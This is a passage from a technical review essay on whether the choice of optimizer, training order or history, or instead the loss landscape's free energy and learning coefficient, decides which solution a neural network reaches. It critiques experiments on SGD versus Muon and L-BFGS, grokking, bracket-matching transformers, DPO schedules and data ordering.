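The ranking also reversed when the pixel became brighter. With a dim pixel, SGD did better than both Muon and Adam on digits without the pixel, the opposite of what Vasudeva and colleagues found with their coloured patch. SGD learns the strongest cue first, which helps if the digit is stronger and hurts if the pixel is. So whether SGD relies on a shortcut more than Adam and Muon do depends on how strong the shortcut is relative to the other cues.

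The free-energy ordering could still explain much of this. Dragutinović and colleagues chose each optimizer's step size for the best performance and did not match training losses across optimizers. They mention weight decay, which acts like a prior, only for Muon's weights. They also measured no proxy for λ.

### Combining sources that were never paired

A second task comes closer to a matched pair. It has seven input sources and seven output channels, and the network must turn the numbers 1 to 4 into four fixed patterns. Each source encodes the numbers differently. Every source and channel has its own layer of weights, but all signals pass through one shared layer of 64 × 64 weights. Training covers only 14 of the 49 combinations of source and channel, so a network can either learn one common representation of the numbers, which also works for the other 35 combinations, or memorise the 14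 separately.

Dragutinović and colleagues report that SGD and spectral gradient descent both reached essentially perfect training loss, but SGD found the common representation and got the unseen combinations right, while spectral gradient descent memorised the training data. The shared layer had an effective rank of 4 after SGD, the minimum for this task, and a much higher one after spectral gradient descent.

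The common route has an advantage under SGD because every training combination that uses it adds to its slope. Weights grow exponentially while they are small, so those on a route with a steeper slope soon become much larger. Spectral gradient descent removes this advantage by updating the routes with equal strength.

Rank measures complexity but is only a rough guide to λ. In a two-layer linear network with at least as many hidden units as inputs and outputs together, λ does not depend on the rank. If the common solution has the lower λ, the posterior should favour it at every temperature, but spectral gradient descent favoured the other solution. If the two solutions have the same λ, temperature does not change their odds, and the two optimizers should have reached each solution equally often.

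In both cases, a single posterior cannot easily explain both optimizers' results, so this is one of the better pieces of evidence for the trajectory view. But nobody has calculated λ for this network, and Dragutinović and colleagues do not say how often each outcome occurs across seeds. A tiny remaining difference in loss could also matter if the effective number of examples is large.

### Counting in skips

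In the same paper, Dragutinović and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sequences that go round a circle of eight numbers in equal skips. A skip of 3 starting from 1 gives 1, 4, 7, 2, 5 and so on, and a skip of −1 counts backwards. The training skips were 1, 2, 3, −2 and −3, and the test skip was −1. With five skips and eight starting numbers, the training data contain only 40 different sequences, which a network could memorise. A network that learned to repeat the previous skip would also handle the unseen one.

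The transformer trained with SGD predicted the unseen sequences well, and the one trained with Muon did not. The same happened in the main version of the experiment, where the missing skip was −2 and SGD's error on it was nearly as low as on 2. It also happened with three or four attention heads per layer instead of two. SGD's final weights used few directions and relied on one head more than the other, while Muon's used both heads about equally.

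The effect is fragile:

- With cross-entropy loss instead of squared error, neither optimizer generalised, and SGD's loss eventually exploded.
- With layer normalisation, or with the fully connected layers that ordinary transformers have, neither generalised.
- With smaller attention heads, SGD struggled too.
- Adam and AdamW failed on the original task, as Muon did.

SGD also needed a step size five times larger in the first layer than in the second to learn at all. Language models normally use cross-entropy, normalisation and fully connected layers, so the experiment is weak evidence of how Muon affects them. Dragutinović and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues in which the language model GPT-2 memorised more when trained with Muon than with Adam or SGD.

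Introducing the skips gradually, on four different schedules, did not help Muon. AdamW learned the unseen skip much better when it updated the weights gradually, with the second head frozen until the first was fully active, than it did in a plain run. Both AdamW runs used the same training data, loss and update rule, so this supports the idea that the order in which weights start to learn affects the rule a network finds. However, how well this worked varied a lot with the step size.

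Dragutinović and colleagues plot the losses but do not match them, and they do not estimate λ. If Muon's network had a lower loss on the training skips, a posterior at a low temperature might give it more probability even though it generalises worse. If the losses were equal and SGD's more compact solution had a lower λ, temperature could not explain why Muon found the other solution. Each run takes minutes on one graphics processor, so repeating the experiment over a few hundred seeds and measuring both the loss and λ would take little compute.

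### Deeper minima from a quasi-Newton method

*Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (Yu and Morozov, 2026) compares SGD with L-BFGS, a standard method that uses the curvature of the loss. Newton's method multiplies the slope by the inverse of the Hessian, which in a quadratic bowl reaches the bottom in one step. A network's Hessian is too large to invert, so quasi-Newton methods such as L-BFGS estimate the effect of the inverse from how the slope changed over recent steps. At each step, Yu and Morozov search along the L-BFGS direction for the step length that lowers the loss most.

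They trained four small networks on 50,000 images of digits: a fully connected network, a convolutional network, a recurrent network and an autoencoder, which learns to compress and rebuild its input. L-BFGS used all the images at every step, and SGD used batches of 64. For each network and optimizer, they trained from 75 random starting points and kept the 48 runs with the lowest training loss.

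L-BFGS reached a much lower training loss than SGD on all four networks. But when Yu and Morozov stopped each run at its lowest test loss, the two methods did about equally well. With further training, the test loss of L-BFGS rose sharply on every network except the autoencoder.

Yu and Morozov also looked for low-loss paths between pairs of solutions. Each path is a straight line plus ten sine curves, which an optimizer adjusts to lower the loss along the path. For every network except the autoencoder, paths between SGD solutions had a lower maximum loss than paths between L-BFGS solutions. They conclude that SGD finds smooth, well-connected basins and L-BFGS finds isolated ones.

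The lower training loss does not by itself challenge the landscape view. The nL term in the free energy favours deeper minima, and an optimizer without gradient noise should act like a posterior at a very low temperature. With 50,000 examples, reducing the loss by 0.01 lowers the free energy by 500, so λ would have to be about 46 higher to cancel it. A noisier optimizer such as SGD would correspond to a warmer posterior, which accepts a somewhat worse fit in exchange for more volume.

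The prior also matters, because L-BFGS produced larger weights. In the fully connected network, which has 42,200 weights, their standard deviation was 0.234, compared with 0.139 for SGD. Under a standard normal prior, this difference adds about 750 to the free energy of the L-BFGS solutions. A training loss 0.015 lower per image would offset this.

Larger weights may also explain part of the difference in path height. A network with large weights gives confident answers, and cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily, so the loss can rise higher between two such networks even if they are no more isolated. The measured heights are only upper limits on the true barrier, since a better search might find a lower path.

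The solutions that Yu and Morozov stopped early make the fairer comparison. Paths between these SGD solutions were still lower than those between the L-BFGS solutions on the same three networks, which is harder to attribute to temperature. But the SGD and L-BFGS solutions had similar test losses and different training losses, and their weights became almost indistinguishable in size for the fully connected and convolutional networks. Yu and Morozov describe the SGD minima as flatter without measuring sharpness, and they do not estimate λ. One could compare the solutions after stopping L-BFGS when its training loss equals SGD's, or lower SGD's step size to see whether it reaches the same deep minima.

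### Choosing an optimizer for its solutions

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) take the optimizer's influence as established in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*. They argue that researchers judge optimizers too much by speed and should also design them to produce solutions with particular properties. The architecture determines which functions a network can represent, and the optimizer helps determine which of those training can reach.

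The paper's main example tests forgetting by training a small network on three scrambled versions of the digit images, one after another, separately with SGD, AdamW and Shampoo. Shampoo rescales a whole weight matrix using averages of past gradients, and without the averaging it takes the same step as spectral gradient descent. All three optimizers started from identical weights, and the results are averaged over ten seeds. The network trained with Shampoo forgot the least, and its hidden layer used fewer dimensions.

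This fits poorly with the results for spectral gradient descent, which led to a higher rank than SGD. The two experiments measured rank differently, one in the hidden layer's activity and the other in its weights, and used different tasks. Both used small networks, so neither shows that this family of optimizers generally leads to simpler or more complex solutions. Pascanu and colleagues also tuned each optimizer separately and used test error to decide when to stop training, so they did not match training losses. They present the examples as illustrations, closer to thought experiments than to new methods.

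Pascanu and colleagues' second example is an optimizer that is slower by design. Suppose each weight is the square of an underlying parameter. Gradient descent on the underlying parameters then moves a weight w at a rate proportional to |w|, so a weight of 0.01 moves 100 times more slowly than a weight of 1 with the same slope. Small weights tend to stay near zero, and deleting many of them after training has little effect. Pascanu and colleagues point out that multiplying each weight's step by a power of |w| gives the same behaviour without changing the network.

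The first objection they consider is that if a change of optimizer can be rewritten as a change of parameters, one might as well keep the optimizer fixed and change the network. They accept this but think that some preferences are easier to build into the optimizer, especially for a large network that is already trained. A defender of the landscape view could use the same equivalence to treat an optimizer's bias as a different prior on the same functions. This works for a rescaling that depends only on the current weights, as in the example, but not in general for Adam and Muon, whose steps depend on the gradient and its recent history.

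### A shared order of learning

An older result suggests the optimizer matters much less. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained many copies of the same network from different starting weights and recorded which images each copy classified correctly after each pass through the data. At almost every stage, nearly all the copies got a given image right or nearly all got it wrong. If they had learned independently, most images would have been classified correctly by some copies and incorrectly by others.

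To compare architectures, Hacohen and colleagues scored each image by the fraction of copies of a network that classified it correctly, averaged over training. On ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, scores from two groups of ResNet-50 networks had a correlation of 0.99. The correlation was 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, and 0.87 between ResNet-50 and the much less accurate AlexNet. They report that the pattern also holds under changes to the optimizer, step size, batch size or distribution of starting weights.

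The order in which networks learn images depends on more than the images themselves. AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers, learned small photographs in an order that had a correlation of only 0.35 with the networks' order. Networks also did not share an order with each other when the labels were random, or on some artificial data, such as overlapping clouds of points.

This fits the close agreement that Mingard and colleagues found between SGD and its variants, but the correlations above compare architectures, not optimizers. A pattern that appears under each optimizer separately doesn't show that two optimizers learn images in the same order. Networks that learn each image at a similar point in training may also use different cues. In the later pixel experiment, networks trained with SGD and with Muon could both label ordinary test images and still disagree on images where the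 two cues conflicted.

Hacohen and colleagues tested 27 copies of ResNet-50 on images from outside the training distribution, including indoor scenes, artificially generated pictures and random noise. The less the images resembled the training data, the less the copies agreed, although they always agreed more than expected by chance. The copies shared an optimizer, so different seeds alone can produce disagreement on unfamiliar inputs. Most of the experiments with Adam and Muon have too few reported seeds to rule out seeds as the cause of disagreement.

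## Networks with the same loss but different algorithms or encodings

Most of the comparisons between SGD, Adam and Muon did not match training losses. Grokking lets us compare two solutions whose losses are closer to equal. A network groks when it fits its training data early, does badly on new data for a long time, and then quite suddenly generalises. Power and colleagues first described this in 2022, in networks learning modular arithmetic. The training loss is close to zero both before and after the jump, so the memorising and generalising solutions must differ in something other than how well they fit the training data.

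### Grokking and steady learning

*Grokking vs. Learning* (Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that grokked with networks that learned steadily, with training and test accuracy rising together. The first task is addition modulo 113, learned by a network with a hidden layer of 512 units. In the second, a small convolutional network sees a 16 × 16 grid of spins from the Ising model, a simple physical model of a magnet. Each spin points up or down, and the network decides whether the magnet is in its ordered phase, where neighbouring spins tend to line up, or its disordered phase.

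Within each task, Manning-Coe and colleagues change only the size of the starting weights, which they multiply by a factor w₀. Large starting weights make a network overfit first. The researchers count a run as grokking if the network takes longer to generalise after fitting the training data than it took to fit the data. Grokking starts at about w₀ = 0.4 on modular addition and w₀ = 3 on the Ising task.

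The researchers conclude that both paths lead to the same features. On the Ising task, the candidate features were the energy, which depends on how many neighbouring spins disagree, and the magnetisation, which is the sum of all the spins. They included ordered grids with unusually low magnetisation so that the energy would be the better guide. In both kinds of network, the activity of nearly every unit in the last hidden layer followed the energy almost perfectly. The match was less clean after grokking, where the units in three of the seeds partly followed the magnetisation.

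On modular addition, networks usually represent each number by sines and cosines of a few frequencies. Manning-Coe and colleagues measure how far each hidden unit concentrates on one frequency:

IPR = Σ w⁴ / (Σ w²)²

Here the w's are the strengths of the unit's weights at each frequency, with sine and cosine counted separately. A unit that uses one component has an IPR of 1, and a unit that uses a sine and a cosine equally has an IPR of 0.5. The average IPR was 0.43 for grokked networks and 0.53 for steady ones, so their units are similarly specialised, but two networks with the same IPR could use different frequencies.

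The networks also can't differ in behaviour on modular addition, because the training and test sets cover all 12,769 possible sums and every seed reached 100% accuracy. Any effect of the training path has to be inside the network.

To look for one, Manning-Coe and colleagues set the smallest fraction of each layer's weights to zero and recorded the test accuracy as that fraction grew from 0 to 1. If A is the area under this curve, the compressibility is

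c = 1 / (1 − A)

A network that keeps perfect accuracy until 80% of its weights are removed and then fails completely has A = 0.8 and c = 5.

On modular addition, networks that learned steadily were more compressible when their starting weights were smaller, but the size of the starting weights made no significant difference among networks that grokked. The abstract reports compression of up to 25 times the base model and 5 times what grokking achieves. The 25-fold figure comes from networks that could lose 95% of their weights with a 5% drop in accuracy.

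Those networks had ten times the weight decay of the main experiments, yet in the body of the paper the fivefold advantage is measured against the main experiments. In a fairer comparison, with the higher weight decay throughout, networks needed about 32% of their weights to keep 95% accuracy at w₀ = 2 and about 5% at w₀ = 1, a sixfold difference. But the claim about shared features does not hold at this weight decay. The average IPR fell by nearly a factor of ten, so the units no longer specialised in single frequencies, and raising the weight decay by a further 30% stopped the networks from learning.

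In *Same features, different encodings*, a conference abstract on the same project, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and Stapleton present the results as a case of path dependence. They add a third task, the MNIST digits, and say that the encodings can differ in efficiency by up to a factor of ten.

### Whether the two paths share a loss and a prior

Within each task, grokking and steady runs have the same data, architecture, loss function and weight decay, so they have the same posterior if the prior comes from weight decay. If the prior is instead the distribution of starting weights, as in the comparisons with random networks, their posteriors differ because w₀ rescales that distribution. A defender of the landscape view could therefore attribute the difference in encoding to the prior.

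The losses do not match exactly either. Among the steady learners, more compressible networks had higher training loss, in a roughly linear trade-off. A lower λ could offset the higher loss, but Manning-Coe and colleagues estimated the LLC of every network and found no relationship with compressibility. A higher loss without a lower λ would be a reversed ordering, though the LLC estimates are probably too rough to establish one. The comparison also leaves out the weight-decay penalty, which could favour networks that started small.

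Two details suggest that the effect depends on the training procedure. First, it disappeared when the batch size went from 64 to 200. For the same number of passes through the data, the larger batch means less noise and about a third as many updates, and either could be the reason. Second, training may have been too short to remove the influence of the initial weights. As a rule of thumb, that takes about 1/(step size × weight decay) updates, which is about 6.7 million for the modular addition networks. They got about 140,000. The Ising networks got about 100,000, roughly what the rule requires for them, and their compressibility showed no clear dependence on w₀. The rule is only a rough guide for Adam, the optimizer used here, and the tasks differ in many other ways.

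With large starting weights, the Ising networks went through a long plateau before generalising, during which their units did not get better at representing the energy. The updates pointed almost straight towards zero because weight decay was shrinking the network and little else was happening. On modular addition, by contrast, the units kept specialising during the plateau, although test accuracy did not improve.

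### Learning coefficients for memorising and generalising solutions

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) use the free-energy ordering to explain grokking in *Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins* (titled *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* in another version). To find out whether the memorising or the generalising solution has the lower λ, they derive λ for networks with one hidden layer whose units square their input, trained on addition modulo a prime p.

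Each hidden unit has 2p incoming weights, because the input encodes the two numbers separately, and p outgoing weights. Multiplying the incoming weights by α and dividing the outgoing ones by α² leaves the network's output unchanged, so each unit contributes 3p − 1 directions that affect the output. For the memorising solution, Cullen and colleagues assume that the hidden weights stay at their random starting values and only the output weights change during training.

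| Solution | Weights counted | λ | Value for p = 53 and K = 1,024 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising | Output layer only | Between ½p(2p − 1) and ½pK | 2,783 to 27,136 |
| Generalising | Both layers, active units only | ½K_eff(3p − 1) | 80,896 if every unit is active |

K_eff is the number of units with nonzero outgoing weights. At equal width, the generalising solution's λ is about three or more times the memorising solution's, so the formulas predict that the posterior favours memorising. The generalising solution has the lower λ only if it leaves at least two thirds of its units unused. But the measured LLC grows with width, which suggests that the wider networks do not contain a small solution plus idle units.

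The two formulas are also hard to compare because a posterior covers all the weights, and the memorising formula leaves out the hidden layer. The derivation of the memorising formula also assumes that the frozen network fits every possible sum, including those held out for testing, which is not memorising in the usual sense.

The generalising formula also cannot describe the loss on the training data. The network in the table trained on 40% of the 2,809 possible sums. With 53 outputs per sum, its training loss is a sum of about 59,600 squared errors. At a solution where all these errors are zero, λ is at most half their number, about 29,800, whether or not the network generalises.

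The evidence that training follows the free-energy ordering therefore comes from measurement. Cullen and colleagues estimated the LLC from the training data alone and found that it closely followed the validation loss, falling as the network began to generalise. The same pattern appeared with other values of p, widths, step sizes and amounts of weight decay. So the networks moved towards a lower LLC at nearly constant training loss, as a posterior would. The final LLC also grew linearly with p, as the formula for the generalising solution predicts, but the upper limit for the memorising solution grows linearly with p too.

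A simpler explanation for the falling LLC is that the weights shrink. Large weights make the loss steeper, and the LLC estimate depends on steepness at any finite sample size. Cullen and colleagues sampled with nβ = 30, which is quite low. One could test this explanation by bringing the networks from before and after the jump to the same overall weight size and then comparing their LLCs.

Cullen and colleagues also found that larger steps made grokking less severe. They measure severity as the average gap between training and validation accuracy over the run, but set it to zero if the network never reaches 95% validation accuracy, so a run that never generalises scores the same as one that generalises at once. Larger steps also lowered the peak LLC, and they suggest that this is because larger steps steer training around high-λ regions. A higher temperature alone should not have this effect,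 because at equal loss it weakens the posterior's preference for the lower λ.

*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) finds that step size has the opposite effect when there is barely enough data to generalise. Tian trained networks with 1,024 hidden units on modular addition. In Tian's theory, each hidden unit climbs an energy function, and near the critical amount of data this function has peaks for both memorising and generalising features. Small steps keep a run in the basin of the generalising peak, while large steps tend to take it to memorising features with higher energy. This is direct evidence that an optimizer setting can change which solution a network reaches on the same data. A tempered posterior with a temperature set by the step size might still explain the result, but testing that would require the loss and λ of both solutions.

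### Free energy and the time to grok

If training moved between solutions like a physical system in a noisy environment, the free energy might also predict how long the move takes. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tests whether the time to grok depends exponentially on the change in free energy, by analogy with the Arrhenius law for chemical reactions. Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, only 168 grokked. In those networks, the logarithm of the delay fell as the change in free energy grew, as the hypothesis predicts, but the fit explained little of the variation. The analysis leaves out the other 332 runs, which have the longest delays.

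The same test on 60 toy models of superposition was inconclusive because the direction of the trend depended on how Lakkapragada detected the transitions. One would expect a weak relationship even if the physical analogy were right, because the Arrhenius law depends on the height of the barrier between two states, and the difference in their free energy does not determine that height. Lakkapragada lists measuring the barriers as future work.

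Lakkapragada also reports, in a footnote, that on a sine-fitting task a wide ReLU network that memorised had a lower LLC than a simple linear model that generalised. The two models had different architectures and did not compete within one posterior.

### Changing the data to change which algorithm wins

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) provide the strongest evidence so far for the landscape view. They try to change which solution a network learns by changing the landscape, rather than only observing which one it learns.

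The task is to decide whether a string of up to 40 brackets is correctly nested, as "(())" is. Li and colleagues removed from the training data every incorrectly nested string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, such as "))((". A transformer can then fit every training example with either the Nested algorithm, which checks that the brackets close properly, or the Equal-Count algorithm, which only compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets. The removed strings are used as an off-distribution test, on which a perfect Nested network scores 100% and a perfect Equal-Count network scores 0%.

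Wang and Murfet want to know which training strings make each algorithm more complex. They use the susceptibility, which estimates how much a trained network's LLC would change if a given string had more weight in the data. To measure it, they sample many parameter settings near the trained network and calculate how the loss on that string covaries with the total loss. They did this for 1,024 strings and compared the three networks closest to Nested with the three closest to Equal-Count.

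The strings with the largest differences were of two types. "Almost nested" strings, such as "(())))", are correct strings with two extra closing brackets at the end. The estimates suggested that these are hard for Nested networks. "Almost equal" strings, such as "))()", have two too many brackets of one kind and have more brackets closed than opened for most of their length. These looked hard for Equal-Count networks. Both algorithms reject both types, so adding such strings does not make one algorithm fit the data better than the other.

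Wang and Murfet built two new training sets by removing some ordinary incorrect strings and adding thousands of strings of one type. They trained 100 new transformers on each of the three datasets, using ten sets of starting weights and ten data orders.

| Training data | Change in estimated LLC | Average off-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 31.0% |
| With "almost nested" strings | Higher for Nested, almost unchanged for Equal-Count | 0.4% |
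| With "almost equal" strings | Lower for both, much more so for Nested | 49.7% |

With "almost nested" strings, all 100 networks learned Equal-Count. With "almost equal" strings, more networks learned Nested than before, but the average rose only from 31.0% to 49.7%. If the 100 runs were independent, that rise would be at least 2.7 standard errors, so it is probably real. The strings were supposed to raise the LLC of Equal-Count but instead lowered the LLC of Nested, so the gap between the two moved in the intended direction, but not in the way the method predicted.

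Both interventions therefore shifted training towards the algorithm that the estimated LLCs came to favour. The prediction could have failed, and it was tested on new networks not used in the measurements.

### What the bracket experiment leaves open

If a solution fits every string exactly, adding copies of strings already in the data should not change its λ. The excess loss on each string is zero at the solution and never negative nearby, so giving some strings 70 times more weight can multiply the total excess loss by at most 70. The near-optimal volume therefore shrinks with the same exponent as before. Only the constant changes, because the landscape becomes steeper in the directions that those strings constrain.

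Steepness affects the LLC estimate. Wang and Murfet sampled with nβ = 100 and a pull of γ = 500 back to the starting point, so a direction with curvature h adds ½ · 100h/(100h + 500) to the estimate instead of ½. That is about 0.08 at a curvature of 1 and about 0.47 at a curvature of 70. The new strings therefore probably changed the volume near each solution at a finite scale, which also changes the free energy. By Wang and Murfet's count, "almost nested" strings make up about 0.5% of random strings, and they are about 18% of the modified dataset. If they raised the curvature 70-fold in ten directions around the Nested solution, its volume would fall by a factor of about 1.7 billion. The result still fits the landscape view, but it may have more to do with the constant terms in the free energy than with λ.

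The proportions on the original data are harder to explain. For a posterior to give Nested about 31% of the probability, the two algorithms' free energies would have to be within 0.8 of each other. With 200,000 training strings, a difference of just 0.07 in λ would create a gap that large, so such a close match seems unlikely unless the temperature is very high. A simpler explanation is that each run settles in one of two basins depending on how it starts. Li and colleagues found that the proportions depend on the starting weights, the architecture and the regularisation.

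Gradient descent could also produce the shift even if volume had no effect, because each kind of string is easier for one of the algorithms to learn from. An "almost nested" string looks correct until the last two brackets, so a network that is learning to check the nesting gets little early evidence that the string is wrong. But the count is off by two, which a counting network can detect, so these strings push the weights towards counting. In an "almost equal" string, the total is only slightly off but the nesting often fails near the beginning, so these strings push the weights towards checking the nesting.

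The only comparison is with the unmodified data, so a better control would help to separate these explanations. One could add the same number of strings that are equally rare but have similar susceptibilities for both algorithms, or strings that a person picks as near misses without measuring anything. If the hand-picked strings worked just as well, the LLC measurements would have added little. According to the paper's description, the "almost equal" dataset also gained about 9,000 more incorrect strings than it lost, which slightly changed its balance of labels.

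Wang and Murfet also speed up or prevent the formation of a circuit in a small language model by changing the loss weight of the tokens that the circuit helps to predict. Ignoring those tokens removes most of the benefit of learning the circuit, so this experiment provides little evidence about which of several solutions with equal loss a network learns.

They acknowledge that their reasoning assumes SGD finds the solutions the posterior favours, which they describe as a hypothesis their results support. But they change the data and keep the training procedure the same, so another optimizer might respond differently. The bracket task would suit the matched-pair experiment, since it already has two algorithms that fit the data and a test that tells them apart. Running the experiment on all three datasets would also show whether optimizers with different preferences respond to volume in the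 same way. If they do, their log-odds should differ by the same amount on every dataset. The "almost nested" data would need far fewer added strings, because the odds can't be measured when all 100 networks learn the same algorithm.

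## The same data after a different history or in a different order

Wang and Murfet changed which bracket algorithm networks learned by changing the training data, but that also changes the posterior. Testing the effect of history requires keeping the data the same, so other experiments try to vary only the history.

### Opposite task orders followed by shared training

Mutlu's experiment is the cleanest of this kind. In each of its 20 pairs of twin networks, one network learned the digits 0–4 and then 5–9, and the other learned them in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits for 10,000 updates, or about 26 passes through the data. During this shared training, 16 of the 20 pairs met Mutlu's criterion for matched behaviour. At the end, the networks that had started with 0–4 averaged 98.6% on the test set and the others 98.5%.

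To compare the hidden layers, Mutlu shows both networks the same 2,000 test images and records the activity of each unit. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) then measures how similar the two sets of activity are:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y each have one row per image and one column per unit, with the column averages subtracted, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is 1 if both networks arrange the images in the same way, even if one arrangement is a rotated or rescaled copy of the other. It is 0 if the arrangements are unrelated. Mutlu's representation-history score averages two layers, the second convolutional layer and the fully connected one after it:

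H = 1 − (CKA of convolutional layer + CKA of fully connected layer) / 2

When behaviour first matched, H averaged 0.139 and ranged from 0.103 to 0.212. The twins gave different answers on about 3.1% of images at that point, and still did on 2.7% after 10,000 updates. If Mutlu measured accuracy and disagreement on the same images, the twins shared almost none of their mistakes, because two networks with error rates of 1.4% and 1.5% can disagree on at most 2.9% of images.

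Longer training did not remove the difference. In five pairs that trained on all ten digits for 50,000 updates, H averaged 0.153 at 10,000 updates and 0.190 at the end, when the accuracy gap was only 0.18 points. With five pairs, the rise in H is too uncertain to rely on. The control with rotated images gave a similar result, with all five pairs matching in behaviour and H averaging 0.162.

Behaviour probably converged because the loss depends only on the outputs. Many arrangements of hidden activity give the right answers, and once a network fits nearly all its training images, the slope of the loss is close to zero and nothing pushes its hidden layers towards its twin's arrangement. The runs also had no weight decay to keep the weights moving. ReLU units stuck at zero may also contribute. Mutlu tested this with LeakyReLU, which passes a small signal where ReLU would output zero. After 50,000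 updates, H was 0.115 with LeakyReLU and 0.155 with ReLU, and it was lower with LeakyReLU in all five pairs.

H alone cannot show that task order matters, because it is above zero for almost any two networks that differ, and Mutlu has no pairs of networks trained in the same task order for comparison.

A smaller result is better evidence. Mutlu froze the networks and trained a new last layer on their hidden activity. With 500 labelled images per digit, the two histories were equivalent to within half a percentage point. With only 50, the networks that had started with 0–4 did 0.58 points better. When Mutlu repeated this with five different starting points for the new layer, those networks had the higher average in 15 of the 20 pairs. If history made no difference, one history or the other would have the higher average in at least 15 of the 20 pairs about 4% of the time. However, Mutlu tried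 four amounts of labelled data, and the advantage was statistically significant at only one.

The 40 trained networks would allow a stronger test without more training. One could calculate H between networks from different seeds, once for pairs trained in the same task order and once for pairs trained in opposite orders. If task order has a systematic effect on the trained network, H should be larger for the pairs with opposite orders.

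### Two routes to the same preference-tuning setting

Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, looks for a similar effect in language models. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model to favour answers that people preferred over answers they rejected, by minimising

−log σ(β · m)

Here m is how much the model has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with a frozen reference model. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a setting the developer chooses.

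Pollanen trained Mistral-7B, an open-weight language model, on two schedules that ended at the same β. The direct schedule was 200 steps at β = 0.01. The detour was 200 steps at β = 0.02 and then 200 more at 0.01. Pollanen measured how much more log-probability per token the model gave to right answers than to wrong ones, averaged over five seeds.

| Test | Direct route | Detour | p-value (paired t-test) |
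|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Following a format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Resisting false claims | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

Pollanen calls this hysteresis, a term from physics for a system whose state depends on how it got there. The logic score fell on the detour for all five seeds. A Wilcoxon test, which uses only the ranks of the differences, gives p = 0.0625 for logic, the lowest value possible with five pairs. None of the three t-tests would be significant after a standard correction for three tests, which requires p below 0.017.

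The logic score is also an average over only three questions. In a separate single run at β = 0.01, the model scored +2.38 on one question and −0.62 and −1.62 on the others, averaging about +0.04. That is about 0.25 below the five-seed average of +0.29 at the same setting, so ordinary variation between runs can be more than half the 0.41 gap between the routes.

The unequal number of steps is a bigger problem. Pollanen finds the detour's worse result more striking because it had twice as much training, but preference tuning can weaken abilities it does not train. When Pollanen varied β for another model, LLaMA-2-7B, a better fit to the preferences was associated with worse logic scores (a correlation of −0.91), although Mistral showed no such pattern.

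The change in β may also have had very little effect. The slope of the loss with respect to m is −β · σ(−βm). In Pollanen's sweep, m ended at about 5 for both values of β, so βm was at most about 0.1 and σ(−βm) stayed close to ½. Doubling β therefore roughly doubles every gradient, and Adam would cancel most of that doubling. If Pollanen used Adam or a variant of it, as is usual for this kind of tuning, the two routes were nearly the same training, run for 200 and 400 steps. A third group with 400 steps at β = 0.01 would show whether β had any effect.

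Even with that control, the shared final phase covers only 800 preference pairs (200 steps with batches of four), so a difference at the end would not show that the effect lasts.

### A fixed order against a fresh shuffle

LeDoux's *The Order Is The Message* keeps the examples and the number of passes the same and changes only the order of examples within each pass. A two-layer transformer is trained with AdamW to add two numbers modulo 9,973, using 300,000 of the roughly 99 million possible pairs.

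| Order of the examples | Test accuracy | Seeds that generalised |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted by the remainder of a divided by 99, then by a | 99.5% after 487 passes | 5 of 6 |
| One random order, repeated in every pass | 99.5% after 659 passes | 6 of 6 |
| A new random order in every pass | 0.30% after 5,000 passes | 0 of 1 |
| Sorted by the answer | 0.01% after 5,000 passes | 0 of 1 |

Guessing gives 0.01%. The network with new random orders memorised its training data but did not generalise. Sorting by the answer prevented the network from learning even the training data.

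The sorted order in the first row supplies information. The network treats each number as an arbitrary symbol, so no single example shows that 198 is as far from 99 as 99 is from 0. Sorting by the remainder puts examples with a = 0, 99, 198 and so on next to each other, which hints at how the numbers are spaced. The network learned this spacing, and its strongest frequency for all six seeds was 101, which is 9,973 divided by 99, rounded to a whole number. Each seed had a different random training set, so the frequency must have come from the order. The order therefore acts as extra training data, and the result does not count against the posterior.

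That objection does not apply to the repeated random order, which was drawn without looking at the sums and so carries no information about them. This comparison is also more interesting, because a posterior would be the same whether the random order repeats or changes.

LeDoux attributes the difference to how each step changes the slope for the next one. If batch B follows batch A in every pass, the extra push from that pairing points in a similar direction each time, and the pushes add up. If the batches are reshuffled before each pass, the pushes point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel. After 100 passes, steady pushes would add up to about ten times as much as random ones of the same size. Many sets of frequencies solve modular addition equally well, so a steady push towards any of them might be enough to start building a solution. This would explain why an arbitrary fixed order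 can help on this task, though LeDoux accepts that it may not help on others.

Several gaps make the result hard to interpret:

- LeDoux ran the freshly shuffled baseline with one seed, while both of the successful orders had six.
- A repeated order also repeats the same batches. Keeping the batches but shuffling their sequence would show which of the two matters, and LeDoux leaves this to future work.
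- The step size fell almost to zero over the 5,000 passes. LeDoux sees signs that the shuffled network was slowly starting to generalise near the end, so order may have changed how long learning takes rather than where it leads.

The effect was much smaller on an easier version with numbers modulo 97 and about a quarter of all sums in the training data. Averaged over five seeds, every order tested led to generalisation, though the test did not include sorting by answer. The repeated random order took 230 passes instead of 253 with strong weight decay, and 1,206 instead of 1,776 with weak weight decay.

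The main result seems to have no published replication as of December 2026. LeDoux has released the code and says the main runs take under 36 hours on one GPU. Earlier work by Wu and colleagues, which LeDoux cites, gives some reason for caution. They ran thousands of experiments on the order of examples and found only marginal benefits on clean data when networks trained to convergence, though they reshuffled examples within each stage.

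### One changed weight

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) test how small a change is enough to alter the outcome of training. They train a network up to a chosen time, copy it and add a small random change to the weights of one copy. Both copies then train on identical batches with identical random numbers, so the added change is the only source of any difference between them.

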